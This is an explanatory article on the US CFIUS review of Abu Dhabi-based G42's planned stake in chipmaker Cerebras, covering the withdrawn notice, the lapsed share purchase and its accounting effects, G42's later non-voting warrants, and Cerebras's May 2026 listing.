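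Cerebras had about 136 million shares outstanding at the end of 2024, not counting staff options. G42's 22.9 million new shares would have made up about 14 percent of the enlarged total. GovConWire, citing Reuters, wrote that G42 would own more than 5 percent of Cerebras, which is true but greatly understates the stake. The new shares originally carried one vote each, so G42 would also have had about 14 percent of the votes, above the 10 percent limit for CFIUS's exemption for purely passive investors.

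G42, Cerebras's largest customer, also received an option to buy further shares at 17.5 percent below their market value. It could use the option only if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services.

### From the notice to "all open issues"

G42 and Cerebras filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS in July 2024. According to EnterpriseAM, the committee was weighing G42's past ties with Huawei. In September the companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive a new series of non-voting preferred shares with otherwise the same rights as before. They argued that non-voting shares did not need a review, and asked CFIUS that month to let them withdraw the notice.

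On 30 September 2024 Cerebras announced that it had filed publicly to list on Nasdaq. It had planned to list in mid-October, but GovConWire reported that month that the unfinished review would probably force a delay.

CFIUS left the withdrawal request open for about six months. By March 2025 some people were blaming the Trump administration, which had taken office in January and was still filling senior posts. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that the controversy began before the election and that G42's China links would have caused trouble under any president. CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal on 27 March. Four days later Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

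The case had lasted about eight months, twice the legal time limits' total of 120 days. CFIUS may not have accepted the notice as complete straight away, or the companies may have withdrawn and refiled it.

### A withdrawal and not a clearance

Cerebras wrote in the notes to the accounts in its 2026 prospectus that CFIUS had "granted the Company's request to withdraw the Joint Voluntary Notice". This wording supports a narrower reading of the outcome than "clearance", the term used in many reports, including by EnterpriseAM at the time and by Reuters as late as December 2025.

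A CFIUS clearance normally protects an investor from a second review, but a withdrawal ends the case without a decision and gives no such protection. So if G42 had bought its shares in April 2025, CFIUS could have opened a new case the following year.

Cerebras wrote that CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal on the basis of two changes the companies had accepted in principle. G42 would leave the existing share agreement and, if it still wanted to invest, sign a new one for non-voting shares. The companies would also remove the prices and volume commitments from their commercial agreement of May 2024.

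Cerebras did not call these changes a mitigation agreement. Because CFIUS cases are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee demanded the changes or the companies offered them, or whether there were other terms. But the companies had already given up the shares' voting rights in September 2024, and the case ended only after they also agreed to rewrite a sales contract. Vacant posts in Washington may explain part of the delay, but not the new contract terms, so CFIUS was probably worried about the commercial relationship as well as the shares.

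The agreement is almost certainly the $1.43 billion purchase commitment. The companies later cancelled it, which helps explain why so much of that sum never became revenue.

### Did giving up the vote put the deal beyond CFIUS's reach?

When G42 gave up its voting rights, it removed the most obvious basis for a review, which was a voting stake above the limit for passive investors. The rules could still have covered G42 if it had contractual influence or access to technical information.

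G42 was by far Cerebras's largest customer in 2024 and could have done it great damage by taking its next order elsewhere. That kind of influence is not normally control in the legal sense. Contract terms come closer, because a small manufacturer that has promised one customer large volumes at agreed prices has less freedom to decide whom else to supply. The share option went further by tying ownership to those sales. Together, these terms arguably gave G42 more say than an ordinary customer has, and the changes of early 2025 dealt with exactly that additional say.

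The case on technical information is harder to judge. Cerebras describes G42 and MBZUAI as customers, vendors, partners or research collaborators on various projects. It also warned investors, without naming G42, that close collaboration with customers and partners may expose its intellectual property to them. But CFIUS's rules count only non-public information needed to design or make the technology. An engineer who trains a model on a CS-3 learns how to use the machine but very little about how to manufacture a wafer-sized chip. Joint development work could reveal more, but it is not publicly known whether G42's staff ever received such information.

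Cerebras's argument was therefore sound about the shares, but in September 2024 G42 still had its supply contract and its option. The withdrawal did not settle whether CFIUS had authority over the revised deal. CFIUS may have concluded that it had none, or that it did but had no remaining reason to use it.

### The worry about China

The legal questions stemmed from a fear that China could get advanced American AI technology through G42. Reuters reported that US officials had this concern about companies in the Middle East, and G42's history with Huawei and its Chinese investments gave them more reason to worry. A large shareholding could have increased the risk, because Cerebras itself vetted the users of CG-1 and might have hesitated to police a customer that owned a seventh of the company.

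The companies mainly replied that G42 would have no vote. G42 had also sold its Chinese investments by then. The companies could also have pointed out that Cerebras needed an export licence to ship machines to Abu Dhabi, regardless of who owned its shares. After the withdrawal, Cerebras thanked G42 and the UAE's leadership for their "commitment to supporting U.S headquartered AI companies", in a statement quoted by NBC Miami.

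That last point is a good answer to the fear about hardware, because blocking the share purchase would not have stopped G42 from getting the computers, and it went on buying them. The point is less reassuring about know-how, and it doesn't address the doubt about whether Cerebras would stand up to an owner it depended on.

### Why the purchase lapsed

CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal only 19 days before the April deadline, and G42 did not buy the shares in time. The companies never signed the new agreement. In August 2025 Cerebras restated the old agreement without G42, which also ended the option.

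Cerebras's accounts show how much the lapsed purchase was worth to G42. A company's promise to sell shares later at a fixed price is called a forward contract, and the company records a liability if the shares gain value in the meantime. At the end of 2024, Cerebras valued its preferred shares at $30.56, which was $15.90 more than G42 was due to pay. For G42's 22,851,296 shares, the difference comes to $363.3 million. This equals the forward contract liability on the balance sheet, so the whole liability came from the G42 purchase.

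Cerebras had recorded a cost of $401.3 million for these contracts in 2024, of which $37.9 million came from shares that a different investor bought that September. When G42's commitment expired in April 2025, Cerebras removed the liability and recorded a gain of $363.3 million. Neither the cost nor the gain involved cash. Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million in 2025, but without the gain it would have lost about $125 million.

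The price is very unlikely to have deterred G42, which could have paid $335 million for shares that Cerebras valued at almost $700 million. Cerebras has given no reason beyond the missed deadline. Nineteen days was little time to negotiate a new agreement, and G42 would have had no protection from a later CFIUS case if it had bought the shares. Cerebras had little reason to hurry, because it could hope to sell the same shares to someone else for twice as much. In September 2025 it sold 30.4 million preferred shares to other investors at $36.23 each.

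### The withdrawn listing

That sale raised $1.1 billion, in a round led by the fund manager Fidelity, and valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion. Days later, on 3 October 2025, Cerebras withdrew its application to list. It said only that it did not intend to carry out the offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) noted that its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, had just said the new funding would not affect its plans to go public. Still, with an extra $1.1 billion Cerebras could afford to wait, and its 2024 prospectus was badly out of date, describing a share sale to G42 that had since lapsed.

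The CFIUS review therefore explains only part of the delay in Cerebras's listing. More than 19 months passed between the first public filing and the listing in May 2026, and the G42 case was open for just under six of them. The review very probably prevented Cerebras from listing in October 2024 as planned. After March 2025 the company was free to list but chose to raise private money first. The wait also benefited its shareholders. Cerebras valued a preferred share at $27.02 in September 2024, and it sold ordinary shares to the public at $185 in May 2026.

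### G42's warrants

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Reuters reported that a new confidential filing no longer listed G42 among Cerebras's investors. Reuters could not find out why. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) repeated the news on 22 December.

G42 became an investor again within weeks. That December, Cerebras gave it a warrant to buy 1,857,516 non-voting Class N shares at one cent each. The warrant was valid for five days and G42 exercised it in January, so Cerebras must have issued it in the last days of December, after the reports. In April 2026, G42 received a second warrant, for 1,655,975 shares on the same terms, and exercised it immediately.

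G42 paid about $35,000 for these 3.5 million shares, or about 1.6 percent of the company. They were worth $650 million at the $185 offer price. In the purchase that lapsed, G42 would have paid $335 million for shares worth $4.2 billion at the same price.

Cerebras accounts for the first warrant as a customer discount. It valued the shares at $152.4 million when it issued the warrant, and it will subtract that amount from its revenue as it records the related sales, possibly until October 2031. It expected to subtract about $61 million in 2026. The second warrant probably had the same purpose. In both cases G42 got cheap shares in connection with its purchases, much as it would have under the cancelled option, but without a vote.

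G42 cannot give itself that vote later, because a Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its holder transfers it to somebody else. A transfer to a company under the same control does not convert the share, and a holder can give advance notice that the share will stay non-voting. Even a buyer of all 3.5 million shares would get only about 0.1 percent of the votes, because the founders and early investors hold Class B shares with 20 votes each.

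Class N shareholders vote separately on charter changes that would harm their class. G42 received about 95 percent of the Class N shares that Cerebras issued before the listing, so it could probably have blocked such a change. This is a normal protection for small shareholders and gives G42 no influence over the business. The fact that Class N shares otherwise carry no vote does not prove that CFIUS influenced the warrants, since Cerebras promised the same class of shares to the American companies OpenAI and Amazon.

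Another shareholder with an Abu Dhabi connection does have votes. The investment fund Alpha Wave Ventures II put $45 million into Cerebras in September 2024, in the round G42 had agreed to join and at the same price, $14.66 a share. The fund's general partner, which may control how it votes, is a joint venture between Alpha Wave Global of New York and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. In March 2026 the fund held 8.1 million Class B shares, more than twice as many as G42 got from its warrants. Those shares carried about 4 percent of the votes after the listing. It is not publicly known whether CFIUS looked at this stake.

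### The listing of May 2026 and G42's stake since then

Cerebras filed publicly for an IPO for the second time on 17 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). In mid-May it sold 30 million shares at $185, which raised $5.55 billion and valued the company at about $40 billion, roughly five times its valuation the previous September. In June Cerebras said it had raised $6.4 billion. The higher figure fits if the banks that handled the sale also used their option to buy another 4.5 million shares.

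G42 may own more than its warrant shares. Its $40 million investment in 2021 would have bought about 1.4 million shares. If it kept them, it held close to 5 million shares in total at the time of the listing, or a little over 2 percent of Cerebras. The December 2025 Reuters report suggests that it had sold them. If so, it sold them to another investor rather than back to Cerebras, because the number of shares from the 2021 round did not change that year. The 2026 prospectus does not settle this because it lists only outside shareholders with more than 5 percent.

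G42 could not sell its shares immediately after the listing because almost all existing shareholders had accepted a temporary ban on sales. Cerebras lifted the ban in stages, starting with some employees' shares on the first day of trading in May. Outside investors could sell some of their shares from late June. By 28 October they could sell nearly four fifths of their holdings, and the ban on the rest ended by 9 November. Neither company appears to have announced a sale by G42, but with a stake this small G42 would not normally have to report one. In December 2026 it could own anything from no shares to a little over 2 percent of Cerebras.
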